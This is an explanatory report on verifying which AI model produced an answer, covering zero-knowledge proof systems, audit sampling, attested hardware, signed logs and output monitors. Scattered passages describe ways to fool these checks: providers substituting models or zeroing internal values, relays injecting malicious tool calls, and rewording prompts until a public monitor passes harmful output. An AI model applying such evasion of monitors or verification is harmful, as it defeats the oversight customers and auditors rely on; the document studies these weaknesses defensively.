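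In practice, the prover computes the "random" numbers itself instead of exchanging messages with the verifier. It gets each number by hashing everything it has produced so far, so it can't know the number before it has fixed its claim. But it can try again with slightly different claims, so the chance that any one false claim passes has to be tiny. Solberg calculates that this chance is about 1 in 2¹⁰³ for Sable.

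### Lookup tables for everything else

Between the matrix products, a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) uses exponentials, rounding and other steps that don't reduce neatly to sums of products. For these steps, the designers fix a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

A method called LogUp does this with fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the computation used 2, 2 and 3. (In a real system, each number would encode an input together with its output.) Then

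1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3)

The left side has one fraction for each use, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the computation used that entry. If the prover had used a 5, which isn't in the table, nothing on the right could match 1/(Z − 5), and the two sides would differ for almost every Z. The verifier therefore tests one random Z, and uses a series of sumchecks to avoid doing the long addition itself.

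The clock arithmetic creates a loophole. If a prover uses the false value p times, the fractions add up to p/(Z − 5), which counts as zero, and the error disappears. This is a practical problem for Sable because its prime p is only about 2.1 billion, while one proof for a 16,384-token text involves about 720 billion lookups. Solberg closes the loophole by splitting the lookups into 726 groups, each too small to contain the same false value p times.

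### Why most systems prove an integer version

A proof establishes exact equations, but floating-point inference doesn't satisfy them exactly because its rounding depends on the order of the additions. Integers add up to the same total in any order, so most designers convert the model to integers, fix every rounding step, and prove that the integer version ran.

The integers also have to stay small, because if a sum could exceed the prime p, a provider could report a result that is off by exactly p and still satisfy the equation. The largest sums in Sable's linear layers stay below 2²⁹, about a quarter of its prime.

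The integer model behaves slightly differently from the original. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on Wikipedia text. The two versions ranked the same token as most likely at 86.3% of positions, and the integer model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A customer might not notice the difference, but a provider would have to serve the integer model for the proofs to match the provider's answers.

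### From zkLLM to current systems

zkLLM made proofs for large language models conceivable in 2024. Solberg reports that it took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens by a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast per weight and token, but unlike zkLLM it doesn't hide the weights, and part of the gain comes from a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many processing cores.

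*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method that splits the computation into pieces, proves each piece, and merges the proofs until one is left. The size of the final proof and the time needed to check it stay the same however large the model is. The paper states that this design can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, but that doesn't mean it is fast enough to be useful.

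The earlier system VerInf was still prohibitively slow for a model as large as Llama 4 Maverick. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, or about 51 seconds per token. FlashProve takes about a hundredth of a second per token with the same model.

### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators from EPFL (a Swiss university), MIT and StarkWare, a company that works on cryptographic proofs. All the performance figures are Anthropic's own, but the code is open source and Llama 4 Maverick's weights are public, so anyone with a suitable machine can repeat the tests.

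Maverick has about 400 billion weights, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only about 17 billion of them. The prover only has to compute with the weights that each token uses. The test used an integer version of the model with 4-bit weights.

The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. A customer downloads this 6.5-megabyte commitment once. For each request, the provider runs the text through the integer model again and produces an 18.8-megabyte proof, several thousand times the size of the text it covers. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, with no GPU.

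One H100 GPU and 24 processor cores can prove about 110 tokens per second, counting all the tokens in the text, including the prompt. According to Solberg's summary, this rate comes from a batch of 24 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, that takes 223 seconds. By default, each proof checks only one generated token, so this setup checks about one new token every nine seconds. A customer who needs a single proof benefits less from batching. *Maverick*, the paper on delegation, cites 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt.

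Anthropic compared the GPU time needed for proving with that of vLLM running the same model on eight H100s. Help Net Security reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across the runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong notes that the comparison covers only prompt processing. Generating text usually takes longer than processing a prompt, so the ratio should be lower for a request with a short prompt and a long reply. Proving every answer would still be far too expensive for a provider at today's prices, but proving a random sample is more realistic.

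The commitment also wears out. It is good for about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. The limit is a consequence of hiding the weights, and Sable shows what happens without such protection. Each of its proofs reveals 153 of about four million small groups of symbols from every block of encoded weights. The error-correcting code makes it possible to reconstruct a whole block from any half of its symbols. After T proofs, a collector has seen a share

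1 − e^(−153·T/2²²)

of the groups, and this reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs. A provider that used Sable for a closed model would soon have published it.

Claude helped optimize FlashProve, which was a good reason to check the result formally. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system, and someone still has to compare them by hand.

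### What FlashProve leaves unchecked

The most obvious restriction is the 1,024-token window, which holds perhaps 750 English words, including the prompt. One use Anthropic suggests is letting a developer show that an advanced model reviewed her code, but few programs worth reviewing would fit. The prover also works only with mixture-of-experts models.

The default check covers even less. It shows only that one token is the model's top choice after the preceding text, and the rest of the reply could have come from any source. To check a 200-token reply this way, the provider would need 200 proofs, which would take about half an hour on one GPU. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, and Anthropic measured no difference in speed. But it accepts some tokens that weren't the model's top choice, so how much it proves depends on the limits the provider sets. A cheaper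 model will often write text that is also plausible under the claimed model.

FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most services use, or where a reply ends. If the model wrote "You can take these together, unless you have kidney disease" and the provider cut the sentence at the comma, the shorter reply would still pass.

Ordinary replies can also fail the strict check without any model substitution. Anthropic's researchers scored 192 stored replies from normal floating-point inference against the integer model, without producing full proofs for them. None of the 192 consisted entirely of the integer model's top choices, which is roughly what the error rates predict. On two sets of text, the integer model's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Even at 6.8%, a 100-token reply would fully match less than once in 1,000 times if positions were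 independent. A failed check therefore isn't evidence of substitution unless the provider claimed to be serving the integer model.

The proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture. The time it takes to generate a proof might also reveal something about the weights, a risk Anthropic left out of the prototype's scope.

None of this is part of a Claude subscription. The repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact, and Ticong found no announcement of a commercial version. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reported that it is testing a different approach on its own production systems, a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic started signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare and harmless fault. The company also replaced the term "provable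 inference" with "inference verification", because it thinks methods other than proofs can provide enough assurance. Such methods seem reasonable for finding faults and intruders inside the company, but they give less assurance to a customer who doubts Anthropic itself.

### Proving the whole reply

Sable fills several of FlashProve's gaps but gives up secrecy. Its proof covers every generated token and the rule for when to stop. It also covers random sampling, because the seed depends partly on a random number that the customer supplies. The provider therefore can't choose the seed, although it could refuse to answer until it gets one it likes.

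| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active | 32 billion weights, all active |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Generated tokens checked | One by default | All |
| Random sampling | Not checked | Checked |
| Reply cut short | Passes | Fails |
| Weights stay secret | Yes | No |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 111–500 MB |
| Time to verify on one core | 21 seconds | 19–56 seconds |

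Proving a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which Solberg prices at 6.4 cents. That is 50 times as long as his own integer serving program takes, and about 90 times as long as SGLang takes with 8-bit floating-point numbers. The SGLang comparison is more relevant to a provider that would otherwise use ordinary software. These are again the developer's own measurements, and the code is public.

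Solberg describes the result as an auditor's proof for open models. A planned outer proof would hide the weights and shrink the file, but most of it hasn't been built yet.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves all the generated tokens. As in Solberg's work, the finished reply is already known, so the prover can run the model over the whole text at once instead of repeating the slower token-by-token generation. It then shows that each token is the right continuation of the text before it. The proofs are zero-knowledge and take 1 to 3.7 seconds to verify.

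DeepProve proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the top speed to 1,855 tokens per minute. The paper has been accepted at CCS, a major security conference, but its speeds are self-reported. GPT-2 is also a very small model, with 124 million weights in the version Solberg mentions, so DeepProve's fast verification is little evidence that verification would be fast for a model of Maverick's size.

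### Proving only part of the computation

Much of the computation goes into proving every multiplication. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only a random part. The provider records the intermediate values of the whole computation, called the trace, and commits to them with a Merkle tree. It then opens the values along randomly chosen paths through the network for the verifier to check. In the researchers' own tests on Llama 2 7B and a small image classifier, this reduced the proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

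The chance of detecting cheating follows the same formula as for INTELLECT-2's sampled batches. A provider that ran a different model would have wrong steps on nearly every path, and a few checks would expose it. A provider that tampered with one path in 1,000 would pass 100 checks about 90% of the time. The method is therefore much better at detecting substitution than a small, targeted change.

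Song's FlashProve-Next applies sampling to ordinary floating-point inference. The serving program runs unchanged while a recorder saves the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. Afterwards, the prover commits to the record and proves a random selection of blocks. Each proof shows that the block's recorded output matches what its recorded inputs should produce, within the expected rounding error. Small errors can't accumulate over the whole model because each block is checked from its own recorded inputs. In tests on five models, nearly four million checks produced no false alarms.

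With the default threshold of 0.5, a provider could skip almost half the computation, or replace almost half the tokens, in every response and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating would far exceed this threshold, since routing a request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work.

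Song acknowledges a larger weakness. From an early layer on, a provider could replace the model's internal values for the prompt with zeros. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, while the check would count only about 4% of the computation as bad. Song excludes this cheat as "exotic" because its only use is to fool the proof system, but a provider trying to do that would have reason to look for it. The effect on answer quality is unknown.

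FlashProve-Next is also the least tested of these systems. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its main proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. A test on a model with 30 billion weights covered one part of the protocol and left the sampled weights public. The goal of proving what providers actually run is attractive, but the system needs outside review before anyone relies on it.

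### What a valid proof establishes

A valid proof that covers every token and the exact decoding rule shows that the committed model would give this answer to this prompt. It doesn't show when the model ran or on which machine, so a provider could replay a stored answer along with its proof. Solberg considers this harmless when decoding is greedy, because a fresh run would give the same text.

A verifier of a Sable proof also needs the full sequence of tokens, including any system prompt. If the provider secretly added instructions, the proof would fail for the prompt the verifier knows. This helps detect hidden instructions, but a company that wants to keep its system prompt confidential would need a design like Song's, which commits to the prompt without revealing it.

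The more serious problem is that a valid proof does not show that the commitment belongs to the named model. A provider could commit to a small Llama model, publish the value as the commitment for "Claude Opus 5", and answer every request with the Llama model. Every proof attached to those answers would be valid. The Hollow-LLM result makes the same general point, that a valid proof of inference does not establish that the committed weights are those of the advertised model.

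The customer therefore needs to get the commitment from someone she trusts, as Ticong notes. If the model is open, she can compute it herself from the published weights. Sable also requires a second value that fixes the lookup tables and other constants, and Solberg warns that neither value must come from the server. A provider that chose its own tables could change the model's behaviour while using the right weights.

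If a model is closed, an evaluator could vouch for its commitment, just as she could publish a hash for attested hardware. If she can work on the company's premises, she could watch the software compute the commitment from the weights she tests. Otherwise, she could ask the company to prove that the committed model produced a sample of her test answers, then publish the commitment with her results. She should wait until she has received all the answers before choosing the sample. Everyone also has to see the same commitment, because a company that could show one to evaluators and another to customers could use a different model for each and still pass both checks.

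The evaluator has to test the version that the proofs cover. If she tests the floating-point model but customers receive proofs for an integer copy, her results apply only approximately to that copy, and a test near a safety threshold could come out differently. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, it is technically tractable and commercially useful to prove which version of a model is running.

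A valid proof can mislead even when the commitment is to the right model. Suppose a developer shows a client a valid proof that Claude reviewed her code and found no problems. She may have asked twenty times, rewording the question until Claude missed a flaw, and kept only the last answer. The client can be sure that the committed model wrote the review, but he would need to see the other nineteen answers to judge how reliable it is.

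## Combining identity checks, provenance and monitoring in a deployment

The client in the code-review example needed a record of all twenty requests, which a proof of one answer can't provide. Identity checks don't detect malware, and a monitor won't notice that the wrong model answered if the answer is good. A company that depends on a hosted model can close most of these gaps by using several methods, each at the stage where it works best.

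| When | Layer | Who runs it | Whom it mainly protects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Commitment to the tested model | The developer and an outside evaluator | Customers and regulators | The evaluator is honest, and everyone sees the same commitment |
| At each request | Identity check | The provider supplies evidence, and the customer's software checks it | The customer | The chip maker's keys are safe |
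| At each request | Signed record | The provider and the customer each sign what they saw | Anyone harmed or accused later | Nobody has stolen the signing keys |
| During and after generation | Output monitor | The provider, and the customer for its own traffic | Users and third parties | The harm is visible in the text |
| Later | Audit sampling | An outside auditor | All customers together | The provider cheats on more than a tiny share of responses |

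### Before launch

An evaluator's commitment to the weights she tested isn't enough for a later investigation, because a new system prompt or a different fallback model can also change the answers. She should publish a list that includes the system prompt, the sampling settings, every fallback model, and the monitor with its threshold. When the provider changes one of these, it adds a dated entry and keeps the old one, so anyone can look up the approved configuration for the day of an incident.

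MIRI is a research nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches rules that the United States, China and other countries might agree on. Developers would give at least one independent body a commitment to every checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) and to the software built around the model, but not the weights themselves. Every system would also need approval before deployment, even inside the company that built it. A register of these commitments would give customers a trustworthy place to look one up, but it depends on an agreement that doesn't exist.

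### At each request

Before acting on an answer, the company's software checks the attested machine's signature, the hashes, and the random number it sent with the request. This takes milliseconds. Proofs such as FlashProve's take far too long to use at this point, so they are better suited to checking a sample of answers later.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) studies relays that customers trust with their own provider keys. A safer model doesn't protect against a relay that alters the model's responses, so the paper proposes that providers sign each response. It compares this to DKIM, an email signature that can still be checked after the message has passed through several mail servers.

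For an investigation, the record of one response should contain:

- hashes of the request as the company sent it and as the provider received it
- hashes of the response as the provider sent it and as the company received it
- the requested model, and the commitment of every model that wrote part of the answer
- each monitor's version, threshold, score and verdict
- what the company's software did next, such as running a command or asking a person
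- the hash of the previous record

The provider signs the part of each record it can observe, and the company adds the rest and signs the whole record. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can delete or rewrite an entry in the middle without being detected. The company could still replace the whole chain unless it regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the company.

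### During and after generation

Both the provider and the company should run a monitor, since they know different things. The provider can compare accounts and stop an answer while the model is still writing it. The company knows which project the request belongs to and which packages its programmers normally use. Its monitor also checks the text after the router has handled it, while the provider's monitor can't detect malware that the router adds to a harmless answer.

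The company's monitor should score a command before the assistant runs it. Xie and colleagues point out that a coding agent's commands run on the developer's machine with the developer's authority, so a warning that arrives a minute later may be too late. Delaying every sentence of ordinary prose, however, would annoy people for little benefit.

### A harmful package

Suppose a software company's coding assistant sends its requests through a router to Claude Opus 5. A programmer asks for better date handling in a billing program, and the answer includes a command to install a package whose name is one letter different from a popular one. The company's monitor holds the command, looks up the package, finds that it was published two days ago, and flags it.

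The investigator first makes sure that nobody installs the package, since it is equally dangerous whichever model recommended it. She then checks the record, which confirms the model's identity if the provider's signature is valid, the key belongs to a machine that checked the approved configuration, and the signed hashes match both the request the company sent and the response it received. If any of these conditions is not met, the identity is unconfirmed, but the model may still be the right one because the router may only have reformatted the text.

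| Identity | Monitor | What she can conclude | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Flagged | The approved model gave this answer to this request | Examine the package and what the model had read, then report to the developer |
| Not confirmed | Flagged | The answer looks dangerous, and its author is unknown | Stop using the router, replace the credentials it held, and ask the provider for its records |
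| Confirmed | Not flagged | The approved model gave this answer, and the monitor found nothing | Use the answer, with the usual tests and code review |
| Not confirmed | Not flagged | The monitor found nothing, and the author is unknown | Have a person approve any commands, and test the endpoint |

If identity is confirmed, the router didn't alter the command. The flag may be a false alarm, since honest people publish new packages too. If the package is malicious, the model may have made up a plausible name that an attacker had already registered, or it may have copied the name from a file in the project. She can test whether the file is the cause by resending the request with and without it. If the package name appears in 15 of 20 answers with the file and in none of 20 without it, the file is almost certainly the cause. The signed record also lets her show Anthropic exactly what its model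 wrote.

If identity is unconfirmed, Anthropic's records are the best place to look next. If they contain a response with the correct package name, someone changed it on the way. If they contain no such request, the router probably sent the question elsewhere or returned a stored answer. Even then, the router's operator may be a victim, since *Rewriting the Response Path* mentions an incident in which attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used software package for running such routers.

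She may have to act before Anthropic replies. Liu and colleagues found that about 2% of the commodity routers they measured injected malicious tool calls. Suppose those routers tamper with one response in 100, and the monitor flags every altered response and one genuine response in 10,000. If a million responses are spread evenly over all the routers, 20,000 pass through malicious ones, which alter 200 of them. The monitor flags those 200 and about 100 genuine responses, so about two-thirds of the flags come from tampering. Only the 2% was measured. At those odds, a flag is enough reason to stop using the router, but not to accuse its operator.

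Unflagged answers can also be harmful. *Rewriting the Response Path* describes an attack in which a relay adds a vulnerability to a code edit that the standard tests don't catch. Confirming the model's identity would rule out this attack, though genuine models also write code that works but is insecure. The attack would show up among answers that are both unconfirmed and unflagged, which are the easiest to ignore. One missing signature means little if 1% of records normally go missing, but a sudden rise to 10% deserves an investigation even if the monitor has flagged nothing.

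### Auditing a sample afterwards

Signatures from attested machines depend on the hardware, so a provider with full access to its own data center could still cheat. An auditor can make that risky by demanding proofs for a random sample of responses. If the provider substitutes another model for a share ρ of responses, and a check never makes a mistake, the chance of catching at least one substitution in n checks is

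1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ

| Share substituted | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks depends on ρ and hardly at all on the provider's total traffic, so auditing is relatively cheap for a large provider. At 72 times the cost of serving, proving 1% of responses adds about 72% to the provider's compute, and proving 0.1% adds about 7%. A provider with a million responses a day needs only 459 proofs to have a 99% chance of exposing a 1% substitution rate that day, which adds about 3%. (Current proof systems cover too little of a normal conversation to be used this way yet.)

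An individual customer gets much less protection from the checks on its own responses. If the provider proves one response in 1,000 and a company sends 2,000 requests a month, only about two of the company's responses get a proof each month. With a 5% substitution rate, two checks have a 10% chance of catching a substitution. The company therefore relies on checks across all customers, which protect it only if the provider treats customers alike. If the provider substitutes every response to just one customer, whose requests make up one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 46,000 checks for a 99% chance of noticing.

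As with INTELLECT-2's fingerprints, the provider must commit to all its responses before anyone chooses the sample. Otherwise, it could run the real model only for the sampled responses. At the end of each day, the provider could combine the day's records in a Merkle tree and publish the root hash. Each customer would then check that the tree contains the answer they received. After these checks, the auditor would announce an unpredictable random number that determines the sample.

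If the provider computed the random number itself from the published hash, it could keep reordering its records until the sample missed every substitution. With 90 checks and a substitution rate of 1%, a sample misses every substitution 40% of the time, so two or three tries would usually be enough. To allow for about 2⁶⁴ such attempts, Song's design, which samples parts of a single response, needs 315 samples. It needs 153 if the random number comes from outside, although that figure also assumes a larger permitted error.

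Imperfect checks need bigger samples. If a check catches a substituted response with probability d, then ρ · d replaces ρ in the formula. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a check that detects only 1% of dishonest responses. If the provider cheats on a tenth of requests, each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it, and about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of at least one detection. The example assumes no false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of even 0.1%, 3,000 checks would wrongly flag an honest provider about three times, so an auditor would have to consider the number of flags instead of acting on the first one.

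Their auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for a proof after the answer arrives, so she doesn't need other customers' texts. By then, the provider has committed to the scores from which it chose each token. The proof measures how far those scores are from the full-precision model's scores for the same choices, so it can allow for ordinary rounding. The method can also reveal a provider that charges for hidden reasoning tokens it never generated. Guo and colleagues report that it reduced throughput by only about 1%. But they assume that the provider cheats on at least 10% of queries and cannot recognise the auditor's requests, and a provider that can recognise them would pass every audit.

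A company whose provider offers no proofs can still test which model an endpoint is serving by examining its answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates in advance how many queries such a test needs. The paper counts requests rather than tokens, because separate requests are independent while tokens within one answer depend on one another. This favors many short questions over a few long ones.

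False alarms add up when a company repeats a test. *API-TAIL* requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation. At a 10% rate, a company that tested an honest endpoint every week could get about five false alarms a year. It should therefore repeat a failed test with new prompts before it confronts anyone.

### Proving that the monitor ran

A provider that claims to monitor its outputs could skip the monitor to save money, or an engineer could accidentally disable it. A signed record of the monitor's verdict is only as trustworthy as the program that wrote it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) uses attested hardware to show that a response went through a particular open-source monitor.

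Their system places the monitor in a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent, including its tool calls. The wrapper starts inside the protected environment, which measures its code. The developer loads the private agent, including its system prompt, only after this measurement. For each response, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and response. A user can then verify, without seeing how the agent works, that this monitor handled this response.

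Jin and colleagues tested three ways of cheating, and verification detected all 10 changes to the monitor's code, all 100 changes to the signed statement, and all 100 changes to the response. Running inside the protected environment made monitoring and generation about 25–38% slower. The signed statement took another tenth of a second to produce and 5 milliseconds to check. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary machine that could run the same agent, mostly because the protected environment needed more memory.

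These costs are modest for a business, but the benefit is limited. One of the monitors, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content in the test, and 41% of its alarms were false, so a valid proof that such a monitor ran is weak evidence of safety. The monitor is also public, so a dishonest developer can try different wordings until a harmful answer passes, then present it with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

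The demonstration also leaves the monitor's identity unverified. The wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter and asked for Llama Guard's verdict, rather than running Llama Guard itself. The signed measurement shows that the wrapper made this request, but not which model OpenRouter used to answer it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust outside services. A stronger design would run the monitor inside protected hardware and check the hash of its weights, or give the monitor its own commitment, as Song suggests for classifiers outside the main model.

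The approved version of a monitor also includes its threshold and rules. With a threshold of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the same weights might flag almost nothing. A provider that wants to keep the weights and rules secret from attackers can use a commitment. An evaluator tests the monitor in private and publishes the commitment with the monitor's error rates. The hardware then checks that the deployed monitor matches the commitment.

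### Monitoring text the provider can't read

Some customers want a guarantee that the provider's staff can't read their prompts. Anthropic published a report with the security firm Pattern Labs on Confidential Inference, which Anthropic describes as tools for processing encrypted data and showing that only servers verified as trustworthy can read it. The technique can also help protect the model's weights from theft.

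A monitor outside the protected server would see only encrypted text, so it has to run inside. It can block an answer without revealing the answer to anyone. Human review of flagged conversations is harder, because someone has to decide which conversations may leave the server.

In the earlier example with 10 million requests, sending every first-stage flag to reviewers would expose about 10,000 innocent conversations. A second stage inside the protected server would reduce that to about 100.

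Customers also need to verify the monitor, because whoever controls it controls what leaves the server. A provider could replace a weapons classifier with one that flags conversations about a competitor, and its staff would then receive those conversations. The attestation should cover the monitor and the rules for releasing text, and customers' software should not send a prompt if either has changed without approval.

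Patterns across accounts, like those in the distillation campaigns, are harder to detect. A protected server could keep a few counts for each account, such as the number of flagged cybersecurity requests, and release only those that exceed a limit. This would catch an account with many risky requests, but it would probably miss individually harmless requests spread across thousands of accounts unless the servers compared requests across accounts inside the protected environment.

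Xie and colleagues propose running the router in attested hardware. A customer could then check which program handled her requests, and the router's operator could no longer read them. The customer would still need evidence about the model that received the requests.

### Fallbacks and agents with several models

An auditor can mistake a legitimate fallback for a substitution. Suppose 5% of a provider's answers come from an announced fallback model, but the records name only the model the customer requested. An auditor who checks 90 responses against the requested model's commitment has a 99% chance of finding at least one mismatch, so she would almost always accuse an honest provider.

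The record should show which model wrote each part of the answer and why the system switched models, including the monitor result that triggered the switch. If Fable 5 wrote the first 80 tokens and Opus 4.8 the next 300, the auditor can check each part against the right model's commitment. Without the monitor result, a provider could call every substitution of a cheaper model a fallback. If the monitor flagged 1% of requests but 6% of answers came from a fallback model, the provider would need to explain the other five percentage points some other way.

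An agent may call several models for one task, such as one to plan the work, a cheaper one to summarise long files, and another to write the code. Each call needs its own record, with a link to the call that started it. Even a small share of missing records affects many tasks. If a task takes 40 calls and the company can confirm the model for 98% of calls, it can confirm every call in only about 45% of tasks, assuming the failures are independent. The company can reasonably require confirmation for calls that lead to commands, payments or messages, and accept gaps for a file summary that a person will read anyway.

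Some of these calls happen on the provider's side, where the company can't see them. Song says that other models may write reasoning summaries and compactions (shortened versions of long conversations that fit the model's window), and that this content needs a separate commitment. Song also doesn't cover whether what outside tools return is true. If a search tool returns a page recommending a malicious package, the answer can still be dangerous even if every model in the chain is the right one.

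### How long to keep the records

Complete records make an investigation easier, but they can contain customers' names, medical details and unreleased code. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects people's privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs does, and that the law on query monitoring is less developed than the technology.

A company can keep the full texts for a short time, say 30 days, and the hashes and verdicts for longer. Anyone who still has the text can later show that it matches the hash. Somebody could work out a short text by hashing every likely answer and comparing the results with the stored hash, so the company adds a secret random value, called a salt, to each text before hashing it. Deleting the salt later makes the hash practically useless for guessing the text.

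A company that keeps only hashes of its assistant's answers can't re-examine the answers when new information appears. If researchers discover in March that a package has contained malware since December, the company can't search for the answers that recommended it or run a better monitor on them. Keeping the commands that the assistant ran would help, and these usually contain little personal data.

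Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, to keep the automatically generated logs of high-risk systems that are under their control, generally for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary coding assistant would not normally count. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, because the amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act doesn't require the logs to contain a hash of the model's weights.

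The GDPR, the European data protection law, already applies and limits the records a company may keep. A company may keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. Possible future investigations can be such a purpose, but they would hardly justify keeping every prompt forever. So the AI Act lets the company decide whether to keep a signed record for the coding assistant, but the GDPR restricts what that record may contain.

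Regulators could one day ask for more. Ansari cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues that companies renting out computing power should act as record-keepers and verifiers for governments. Nobody has worked out how this would work for huge numbers of small API requests, and the training-compute thresholds Ansari reviewed impose no duties on inference.

### What companies use in late 2026

Monitoring is the most mature layer. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor live traffic, restrict accounts, and tell developers which model answered after a fallback. Without the provider's help, companies can add their own monitors, keep signed logs, and, for a few dollars, test endpoints by examining their answers.

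noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* gives Google's Private AI Compute as an example of hardware attestation in production, but the large model APIs don't yet offer customers identity checks based on it. A customer who wants attested inference with an open model can rent protected machines and set it up herself.

Proofs of individual answers are still at the prototype stage. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's prover needs one 80-gigabyte GPU and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so outsiders can try it. According to noze, the startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and says it supports up to 16,000 tokens. Infobae reports that Attestable claims speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second but hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't confirm the figures. IMMACULATE has public code, as does the proof of monitoring by Jin and colleagues, but both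 are research systems. Provider-signed answers need no new cryptography, but the large providers in Ansari's review don't yet offer them for this purpose.

Ansari counts 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems while they run, 15 of which rest on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. But the rating measures only whether the technology exists, and Ansari says that it holds against ordinary users when the deployer cooperates, so it offers little reassurance to a company that suspects its own provider. The ratings also involve judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

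Developers have their own reasons to adopt identity checks. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that verifiable inference would help them detect insiders and tampering. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs could also help verify compliance with requirements to slow AI development. Internal security seems the more likely first use, because a company can introduce checks for that purpose without an agreement with anyone else. Customers would benefit only once the company let outsiders check the results.

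Until then, customers can ask for better terms. Ticong suggests that buyers ask which commitment a check authenticates, which parts of the output it covers, and what deviations it allows. A large customer could also write the answers into its contract and require the provider to announce model changes and keep records for an agreed time.

### Outside the design

Each of these layers requires a provider that signs, a company that keeps records or an auditor with access. A person who downloads Qwen's weights and runs them on her own computer needs none of these parties, so no provider issues a record and no monitor reads the output unless she installs one. Ansari notes that further training can remove safeguards built into a model, while controls on outside platforms can remain. For example, if she used the model to write a malicious package, the package registry could still detect and delete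 it.

Monitoring also misses text copied from outside the deployment. A programmer might ask a model a question through his private account, paste the answer into the company's billing program, and delete the conversation. The company's records would contain no such request, and the provider's record would be under an account the company doesn't know about. If the investigator later found that account, she could match the hashes only if the programmer had left the text unchanged, because renaming even one variable would produce a different hash.
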